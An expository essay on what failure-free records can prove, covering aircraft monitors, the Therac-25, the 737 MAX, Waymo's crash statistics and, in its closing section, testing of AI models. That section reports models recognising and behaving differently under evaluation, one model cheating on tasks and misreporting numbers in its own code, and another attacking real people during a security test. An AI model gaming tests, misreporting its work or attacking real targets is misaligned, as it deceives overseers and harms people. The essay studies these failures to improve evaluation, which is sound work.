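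Littlewood and Rushby think a monitor that checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight. They recommend taking a monitor's rules from the safety case. Critical software usually meets its detailed requirements, so a monitor that checks those requirements again will find little, and it will miss any hazard they omit.

### False alarms

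Littlewood and Rushby think the A340's designers probably suppressed the low-fuel warning to avoid false alarms. The temptation is understandable. A monitor that checks a flight computer ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so if one check in a million raises a false alarm, there will be one about every 28 hours. If the computer gives a dangerous command once in 10 million hours, crews will see about 360,000 false alarms for every real one. They will soon learn to ignore the monitor, or someone will switch it off.

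When a monitor acts automatically, a false alarm can itself be dangerous. On American Airlines flight 903 in May 1997, the pilots of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and therefore as a sign that a data link had failed. The aircraft was rolling that fast, so the monitor reset the link, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank for a while.

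The monitor on flight 903 worked as specified, so proving that it contained no faults would not have helped. The rule it followed was a poor guide to whether the link had failed. Such a rule is sometimes wrong, so it has its own failure probability, which the argument for *p* × *q* doesn't cover.

Littlewood and Rushby estimate that a monitor is already very useful if the chance that it has a fault that makes it miss dangers is as low as one in 1,000. Where a false alarm could cause a disaster, the chance of a fault that produces false alarms may have to be as low as one in a million, unless testing shows that a faulty monitor would rarely raise them.

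### Long records with few demands

Operating experience shows whether a monitor catches dangerous commands only when the main system gives them. If a fleet flies 100 million hours and its flight computers give ten dangerous commands, all of which the monitor catches, the monitor could still miss up to 26 percent of dangerous commands, at 95 percent confidence. If the computers give no dangerous commands, the 100 million hours provide no evidence about whether the monitor would catch one.

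An accident record for the whole system therefore cannot show how much the monitor contributed. In every row of the next table, the system averages one accident per 100 million hours, so it has a 90 percent chance of running for 10 million hours without one.

| Main system errs dangerously | Monitor misses | Monitor steps in, per 10 million hours | Accidents per 10 million hours without the monitor |
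|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 million hours | Every error | Never | 0.1 |
| Once in 1 million hours | 1 error in 100 | 10 times | 10 |
| Once in 10,000 hours | 1 error in 10,000 | 1,000 times | 1,000 |

The clean record alone doesn't show whether the monitor is necessary. The monitor is unnecessary in the first row, but removing it in the third would lead to an accident every 10,000 hours. Counting the monitor's interventions would distinguish the three cases.

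Testers can also create demands by feeding the monitor dangerous commands. These commands have to resemble the errors the main system will make, which is hard because the most worrying errors are those that nobody has thought of.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) began selling in late 1982. Only eleven were in use, but they gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs how this happened.

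The Therac-25's predecessor, the Therac-20, also had a computer, but independent circuits checked the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks prevented unsafe settings. AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware on the Therac-25 and relied more on software, some of which came from the earlier machines.

If a Therac-25 operator entered the wrong beam type and corrected it within about eight seconds, part of the machine could be left set up for one type and part for the other. In March 1986, at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, this happened to a patient who should have received 180 rads. Simulations later indicated a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, and he died five months after the accident. The clinic had treated more than 500 patients with the machine over two years without a serious accident. By the rule of three, that record cannot rule out an accident rate of one in 167 patients.

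The Therac-20 had the same software error. After the accidents in Tyler, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, worked out why his Therac-20 kept blowing fuses and tripping breakers. This could happen three times a week when new students started using the machine, then stop for months. The students made unusual corrections at the keyboard, some of which triggered the error, but the machine's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

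The Therac-20's software had therefore been failing for years without injuring anyone. The blown fuses showed that the protective circuits were intervening, but the clinic treated them as a nuisance until Borger investigated. Anyone who judged the software by the absence of injuries would have credited it with safety that the circuits provided.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors, partly on the grounds that testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. The company's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Even 2,700 hours without a failure would support a claim of no more than one failure in 900 hours.

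The machine's operators were a weak final safeguard. In Tyler, the screen showed a low-priority pause and "Malfunction 54", a code the manual did not explain. The operator was used to frequent pauses that had never done any harm, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. She could not see or hear the patient because the video display was unplugged and the audio link was broken.

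AECL eventually added a circuit that measures the radiation and stops the beam after a single excessive pulse. It works independently of the software, so it also protects against undiscovered errors. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* reports that the company's inspectors had tried to verify the software for beam scanning and energy selection. They found no faulty paths, but the code was too complex to give them high confidence, so AECL fitted interlocks that did not depend on the computer. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson reported in *The Therac-25* that software often controlled the hardware backups that some makers still provided.

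### The pilot as the override

Boeing relied on 737 MAX pilots to override MCAS, a new automatic function that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed a high angle of attack. A false reading from one sensor was enough to activate it. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation board (NTSB), compares how Boeing expected pilots to respond to a false activation with how three crews responded.

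Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem from the moving trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier controls. It also assumed that they would immediately counter the movement and, if it continued, follow a memorised procedure that includes switching off the electric trim. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions, and Boeing relied on them to classify an unwanted activation as "major", two steps below catastrophic.

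Boeing checked its classification with pilots in a simulator, but the tests moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate a faulty sensor. In the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, along with alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

The first crew, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, countered several nose-down movements before the captain switched off the electric trim. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again. The crew then trimmed the aircraft by hand and landed safely. On the aircraft's next flight, there were more than 20 nose-down movements. A different crew countered most of them but not the last few, and all 189 people on board died.

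In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently switched off the electric trim after MCAS had pushed the nose down a second time. The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data suggest that the trim was back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

The sensor failure that made the override necessary also made it harder to use, so multiplying the chance of a sensor failure by pilots' average error rate would understate the risk. The error rate has to come from tests that include every alarm the failure would set off.

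Three flights are too few to measure how often crews would have handled such a failure. But if crews could handle 99 out of 100, we would expect about 198 safe landings alongside two crashes. The NTSB describes one such landing, although others may have gone unreported.

In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and the industry found no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider the combined effect of all alerts on pilots, and that the FAA develop ways to validate assumptions about pilots' reactions. To show with 95 percent confidence that crews stop 99 failures in 100, about 300 representative crews would each have to face the full set of alarms in a simulator without advance warning, and all of them would have to succeed.

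## What do hundreds of millions of driverless miles show?

A driverless taxi has no human driver on board to take over, so the public case for its safety relies heavily on its driving record. By the end of 2015, Google's test cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles, nearly always with a trained person ready to intervene. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026.

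### The 275-million-mile sum

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, worked out how far driverless cars would have to go to prove themselves. They started from the 32,719 people who died on US roads in 2013, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For 95 percent confidence that a driverless car is no deadlier than human drivers, the number of miles without a death has to be

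*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

This is the rule of three applied to miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years.

That distance is enough only if nobody dies. With one death it rises to about 435 million miles, and even then the cars have only matched human drivers. Showing that they are better takes far longer when the improvement is modest. If *H* is the human rate and *λ* the car's true rate, the distance that gives an 80 percent chance of demonstrating the difference with 95 percent confidence is about

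*n* = *λ* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*H* − *λ*))²

The distance needed to prove an improvement varies inversely with the square of the gap between the two rates, so small improvements take many more miles to prove. Showing that cars cause 20 percent fewer deaths would take 11 billion miles, and showing that they cause 5 percent fewer would take 215 billion. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so proving a reduction in them would take far fewer miles.

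| What the miles have to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20 percent, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 percent below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show driverless cars were safe through test-driving alone before selling them. They recommended other kinds of testing, pilot schemes and regulations designed to change as evidence came in.

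A large improvement is easier to demonstrate. If driverless cars cause 80 percent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, a test of about 580 million miles that allows up to two deaths would have an 87 percent chance of showing that they are safer. Waymo has driven roughly half that distance so far.

### Three serious crashes

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by June, just short of 275 million. It says it drives millions of miles a week, so it must have passed that mark during the summer. Waymo still considers its mileage too small to draw firm conclusions about deaths, and it does not report fatal crashes separately. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record with no deaths would only just count as evidence of an improvement on human drivers.

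The record is much stronger for less extreme outcomes. Waymo counts crashes in which someone was seriously injured or killed, whoever was at fault, and compares them with the number expected from human drivers. Its cars had 0.01 such crashes per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers, a 95 percent reduction. Waymo reports this as 55 fewer crashes, which implies that its cars had 3 and human drivers would have had about 58. The next table gives counts for each city, derived from Waymo's percentages, with 95 percent upper bounds.

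| Area | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes | Expected from human drivers | Upper bound per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 9.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 2 | 33 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| All | 271.3 | 3 | 58 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

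Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The result is convincing in Los Angeles but weaker in Atlanta, where average human drivers would have had a 15 percent chance of covering the same distance without a serious crash.

Waymo calculates its confidence intervals from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. A count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8. The true reduction in serious crashes could therefore be anywhere from 85 to 99 percent, provided the benchmark is right. The count may also rise, because Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as unknown until it obtains the report.

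Crashes involving airbags or lesser injuries are more common. Waymo's figures imply about 80 crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, where human drivers would have had 437. They also imply about 183 crashes with a reported injury, against 1,024. Both reductions are about 82 percent. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes involved one vehicle running into the back of another. This type also showed the smallest improvement, 48 percent, among the types with a clear result.

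### Compared with whom?

How good Waymo's record looks depends on the benchmark it is compared with. Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash reports and estimates of miles driven by passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy central districts have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs.

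The comparison also has to count crashes the same way for both groups. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles, while a collision between a Waymo car and a human driver adds only one vehicle to Waymo's count. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the 1.9 figure would make its cars look much worse than they are, so Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both groups.

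Many crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo assumes that 32 percent of crashes causing any injury go unreported, and raises the figure for human drivers to account for them. Without this adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, instead of 82. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably favours the human drivers slightly.

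Hunter College and Open Plans, a New York advocacy group, have disputed Waymo's safety claims by comparing its serious crashes with those of New York's ride-hail drivers. People who drive for a living are a reasonable comparison for a taxi service, and probably a tougher one than the general public. But the comparison rests on very few events. With only three serious crashes in Waymo's own tally, its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles. The record can't show whether Waymo is better or worse than drivers whose rate falls within that range. Waymo argues that no public source gives both crashes and mileage for ride-hail drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

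### An outside count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, checked Waymo's claim with a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), while people often don't report real crashes. So the researchers read every account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police.

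They judged that 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes were or might have been worth reporting. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95 percent confidence interval 60 to 75 percent).

This interval accounts for chance but not for the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count, which has a large effect. They were confident about only 25 of the 64 crashes, and counting just those would make the reduction 88 percent. Counting all 372 driverless crashes in the sample, including the most minor scrapes, would make Waymo's rate 83 percent higher than the human rate. Neither extreme is a fair comparison, and including the doubtful cases was the cautious choice. The comparison of injury crashes depends less on this judgement, and there Waymo's rate was 81 percent lower.

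Part of that difference comes from empty cars. Nearly half of the 64 crashes involved an empty Waymo car, and 81 percent of those caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent when the car had passengers. Waymo's airbag figures suggest that empty cars are not the main explanation, because the airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

The results varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there, too few for the figure to be reliable. The San Francisco result is harder to explain because it is based on 25 crashes, and Waymo's own page reports a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes for the city.

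Much of the disagreement seems to come from the human benchmark. The next table compares the two sets of injury crash rates per million miles, without Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes.

| City | Waymo's benchmark, unadjusted | Institute's human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The two figures agree almost exactly for Phoenix and Los Angeles, but for San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times as high. This is probably because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gave most weight to the dense districts where it does most of its driving. Waymo's approach makes more sense for judging its cars, but it means the 90 percent figure depends heavily on how well the weighting works. Waymo's current injury rate in San Francisco would be about 64 percent lower than the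 institute's figure, if that figure were raised by the same allowance for unreported crashes.

So the improvement is clear, but its size is uncertain. Two research teams using different methods, one of them independent of Waymo, found large reductions overall. Teoh and colleagues add that beating human drivers does not make a car "safe", because the human average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Waymo is the only company that publishes the mileage needed for such a study.

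### A fault that came with an update

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove around the front of it and past children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation after seeing the incident in the news. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. It had therefore driven roughly 120 million miles when the problem became known.

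The regulator reasoned that the system had driven so many miles that it had probably done the same thing before. Waymo's later recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), instead traced the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August. Waymo's cars had long had a feature that stops them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and afterwards a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes drive on because the software classified the car as being in the way.

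Most cars received the release in mid-September, and the first known incident followed about a week later. If Waymo's account is right, the fault could not have appeared during the earlier 100 million miles, because the software used then did not behave this way. Waymo installed a correction in all its cars between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

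The August release drove some 14 million miles in the roughly seven weeks it was in general use before the correction. Even with no deaths, this would only support a claim of at most 21 deaths per 100 million miles, about twenty times the human rate. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because dividing them would leave too few for a useful comparison. Researchers studying older technologies such as automatic emergency braking even combine data from different manufacturers. Pooling is a sound way to measure how the service has affected road safety so far, but it gives weaker evidence about how safe next month's software will be.

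No crash table includes the school-bus fault, because nobody was hit. Even a fault that injures people can go unnoticed when the overall crash rate is low. Suppose an update made Waymo's cars cause one extra serious crash every 50 million miles. If that fault had been present throughout the record, there would have been about 8 serious crashes instead of 3, still 86 percent fewer than expected from human drivers.

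Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a frequent critic of the industry's claims, objects to judging safety by the average alone. He thinks a driverless car should also avoid driving that would be negligent in a person, and should not shift risk onto vulnerable people such as pedestrians. The school-bus incidents illustrate his point. Parents in Atlanta could accept every figure on Waymo's page and still object to cars that drive past children leaving a bus.

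### After the correction

When it announced the recall, Waymo said its software changes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), and the car drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out.

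Here the human backup turned a correct stop into a violation. The remote assistants mainly see scenes that are difficult for the software, so their error rate on ordinary traffic would be a poor guide to how often they help. Five human drivers nearby also passed the same bus.

In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the correction had been adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and 6 in Atlanta. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March.

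Eight months without a citation is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a citation requires someone to notice and report the car. The right measure for this fault is the probability of failure each time a car encounters a stopped school bus (the probability of failure on demand), not total mileage. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of at most one failure in a thousand encounters would take 3,000 encounters without a violation.

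### Roads outside the record

Both Waymo's comparison and the institute's study leave out freeways, so neither shows how safely the cars drive there. Teoh and colleagues found that freeways account for 22 percent of human drivers' reported crashes. Several of Waymo's recent problems happened on freeways and other fast roads.

In May 2026, Waymo recalled its cars because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). It issued another recall in June because cars had driven into freeway construction zones. According to the report filed with NHTSA (2026), the software either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo had already restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes.

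California barred Waymo from its freeways in November, and within days the company issued two more recalls, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. One was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars failing to stay stopped when police direct traffic by hand. The recalls affected 4,488 vehicles, the entire fleet, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

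Waymo could add another hundred million miles on city streets without learning how its cars behave when a freeway lane is closed.

### Why Waymo relies on a safety case

Waymo says that its crash record measures the effect of a service already on the road, and does not present it as proof that its cars are safe enough. It says that the decision to release new software depends on a safety case, which has to show "absence of unreasonable risk" by criteria that Waymo sets before release. Waymo then uses the crash record to check whether this process works.

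This division makes sense because a new release has no record when someone has to decide whether to install it. It resembles the argument for airliner software, where a good service history over many programs supports confidence in the way developers produce them. Waymo's process has a mixed record. The cars it approved have had few serious crashes, but between December 2025 and November 2026 Waymo issued at least five recalls for behaviour that its checks before release had not prevented.

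Waymo also cites simulations for deaths, the outcome on which it has the least data. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with a simulated Waymo car. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results make a reduction in deaths plausible. But human mistakes caused these crashes, so the simulations can't reveal deaths that a driverless car might cause in ways people don't.

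### Adding prior evidence to the miles

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much such evidence could reduce the mileage needed. In their example, the makers aim for a car a hundred times safer than human drivers, with a fatality rate of *ε* = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. Before road testing, the assessor has confidence *θ* that the car meets this goal. The testing needs to support only the weaker claim that the car is no deadlier than human drivers, whose rate is *p* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸.

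Conservative Bayesian inference then assumes the least favourable case. If the car meets the goal, it only just does so, and if it misses, it is barely worse than a human driver, which makes it as hard as possible to tell the two apart. After *n* miles without a death, the two possibilities have weights of *θ*e⁻ⁿᵋ and (1 − *θ*)e⁻ⁿᵖ. Confidence reaches 95 percent when the first is 19 times the second, which gives

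*n* = ln(19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*) / (*p* − *ε*)

The table applies their method to three levels of prior confidence. The 10 and 90 percent figures for no deaths are theirs. The last column follows from their formula for a record with one death.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 1.96 billion |
| 50% | 273 million | 1.76 billion |
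| 90% | 69 million | 1.56 billion |

An assessor who starts with even odds needs almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, while one who is already 90 percent sure needs a quarter of it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from a simple fallback that engineers can verify by conventional means. In that case, the shorter distance is justified only if the evidence for the fallback supports that confidence.

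A single death eliminates the advantage. The assessor has said that the car probably meets the goal, but not by how much, and the calculation allows for a true rate as low as one death in a million billion miles. A car that safe would almost certainly not have had a fatal accident, so one death is strong evidence that this car is less safe than that. Kalra and Paddock's method, which uses no prior belief, would require 435 million miles after one death. An assessor with reason to think that no car could be that safe would need fewer miles than the table shows.

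The same method shows how much an earlier version's miles can count toward a new release. Suppose the earlier version has completed the 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further driving. If the assessor is 99 percent confident, it needs another 19 million miles without a death, and at 80 percent it needs 170 million, more than the original version did. At two million miles a week, Waymo's pace in autumn 2025, 19 million miles would take more than two months, longer than the seven weeks or so that the August release was in general use.

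## Can tests show that an AI model's rare failures are absent?

Waymo took years to accumulate 271 million driverless miles. The most widely used language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, handle more requests than that in a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of daily requests in the billions, while a typical test set contains hundreds or thousands of prompts.

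Each request to an AI model is a demand, so the rule of three applies. Suppose a maker sends a new model 100,000 prompts that fairly represent future use, and none produces a failure. The failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, which at a billion requests a day would mean up to 30,000 daily failures.

| Test prompts without a failure | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate | Most failures per day at a billion requests |
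|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 300 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

If a model has handled 100,000 test requests without a failure, an assessor who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would give only about even odds that it will handle the next 100,000 without one. A service that handles a billion requests a day receives that many in less than nine seconds.

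How much rare failures matter depends on the kind of failure. A service can keep running if it gives 30,000 wrong dates a day, but giving out even one set of working instructions for a chemical weapon may be unacceptable.

Running 3 billion test prompts is conceivable, because it amounts to three days of traffic. Judging the answers is harder. One person spending a minute on each would need about 5,700 years, so makers rely on automatic graders, and people may not know when to trust them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher writing as peralice describes testing Claude Fable 5.2, a model made by Anthropic. Graders marked some of its runs as cheating, but the model's account of its work sounded so honest that peralice first suspected a bug in the graders. Closer inspection showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code.

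Requests are also a poor unit for agents, which may take thousands of actions to complete one task. If each action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, a task with 1,000 actions has about a 1 percent chance. OpenAI says tests should match real use in task length as well as content. It paused internal use of a long-running model after incidents, then built new tests from the failures it had observed.

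### Right once, wrong the next time

Unlike the reactor's shutdown program, a language model usually generates each word partly at random, so a prompt that produced a good answer once can produce a bad one later.

A model can score well on a single try and still answer many questions inconsistently. Suppose it has a 97 percent chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly, and every try is independent. It will get about 15 questions wrong in one pass. If a question counts as correct only when the model answers it correctly five times in a row, the score falls to about 86 percent (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86), with about 70 questions answered wrong at least once.

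Another model might always fail the same 15 questions and answer the rest correctly. Its score would stay at 97 percent if the test were repeated, so a single pass is not enough to distinguish the two models.

Trying each of many randomly chosen prompts once gives a fair estimate of the overall failure rate. It doesn't show that any particular prompt is safe, and an attacker can send the same prompt repeatedly. If a prompt gets a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries on average, someone who sends it 3,000 times has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one.

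### Inputs that users and attackers choose

As with any past record, the bound of 3 in 100,000 applies only to requests similar to those in the test. If one request in 1,000 is of a kind the tests left out, and the model fails on all of those, the upper bound rises from 30,000 failures a day to about a million.

The demands on a reactor's shutdown system depend mostly on the plant's physics, which changes little from year to year. A language model has no such stable operational profile. People find new uses for more capable models, and attackers look for inputs that make them fail. If an attacker publishes a prompt that works, others can copy it, and an input that was practically absent from the test sample becomes common. A random sample of earlier requests would not have predicted how often that input arises.

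In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI try to make testing closer to real use. They take conversations that users had with an older model, with identifying details removed, and delete the older model's last reply. The new model writes its own, and the researchers count the failures. After release, they can make the same count on real traffic to check their forecast.

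In tests with GPT-5 models, the method predicted correctly 92 percent of the time whether an error would become more or less common, among errors whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, according to the news site The Decoder. *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) points out that the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, behaviour just below that threshold could still occur almost 5,000 times a day. The replayed conversations were also with the older model, so they contain few of the requests people would make only because of the new model's abilities.

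### Versions that replace each other within weeks

A model in heavy use accumulates evidence much faster than a car. Three days at a billion requests a day without a failure would support a claim that the model fails at most once in a billion requests, as long as the model stayed the same and someone would have noticed any failure. But that evidence arrives after release, when the model's responses have already reached users, and the maker may soon replace the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* announced two new models in the same month as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had trained them with methods similar to Astra's, which is a reason to expect similar behaviour but doesn't justify counting Astra's requests as theirs.

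The model is also only one part of what people use. Companies add a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that precedes each conversation, and may connect the model to a web browser, an email account or a payment system. With access to a payment system, a model can make a harmful purchase rather than only suggest one. Changing these additions can alter the failure rate even if the model stays the same.

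Findings about how models behave can go out of date within days. peralice published evidence that models often keep cheating even when a test is obvious. Four days later, Fable 5.2 proved to be an exception.

### When a model suspects a test

Unlike a beam, a language model may behave differently in a test because of signs that the situation is artificial, such as a company with an implausible name or a password left in an obvious place. In December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests models before release, reported that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs that it might be in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report on the work (凤凰网科技, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*,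 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

Good results prove less when the model raises the possibility of a test in 96 percent of runs. If 1,000 such runs contained no bad behaviour, the rule of three would normally put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.3 percent. A sceptic who counted only the 40 runs in which the model did not raise that possibility would put it at 7.5 percent.

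The figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved better because it suspected a test. A model can consider that it is being tested without concluding that it is, and a model that behaves the same either way gives valid results even if it recognises every test. A test may also be unrealistic even if the model never mentions the possibility of being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separately measured how often models raised the question unprompted and how well they could tell tests from real use when asked. The models could tell them apart, but differed in how often they raised the question unprompted.

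To find out whether a model's suspicion of being tested matters, researchers have to compare its behaviour with and without that suspicion. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs on tasks that gave it an obvious chance to do so. After peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the figure fell to 7 percent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a few days and used only one type of task, and peralice calls the results tentative.

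Anthropic has tried changing the model's internal state instead of the prompt. According to a passage from one of its reports, quoted by Ivanov in a forum post, researchers suppressed an internal pattern associated with being tested, and misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended) increased moderately. Suppressing random patterns had a much smaller effect, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the increase.

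Anthropic used tools that read Mythos 5.2's internal states and had another model judge the results. The judge found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's automated audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says almost nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect.

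The correction may sometimes need to allow for models doing worse, rather than better, in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. During long tasks, the models had to respond properly to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose for the test made them worse. This may help explain the effect of the line peralice added, which stated that behaviour was being measured.

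A model can also be wrong about being in a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons that nothing is real. That advice is sound, because a model could reason the same way while attacking a real target. But Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that models may behave badly more often in tests than in use.

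Chinese models, like American ones, can recognize tests. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level in a few months.

### Forecasting from near misses

If a model gives only acceptable answers in a test, some prompts may still have come much closer than others to producing a harmful one, but a count of failures doesn't show this difference. Jones and colleagues use it to forecast failures. For each prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model will respond with a particular unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is writing a specific harmful sentence, they can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, without waiting for the sentence to appear.

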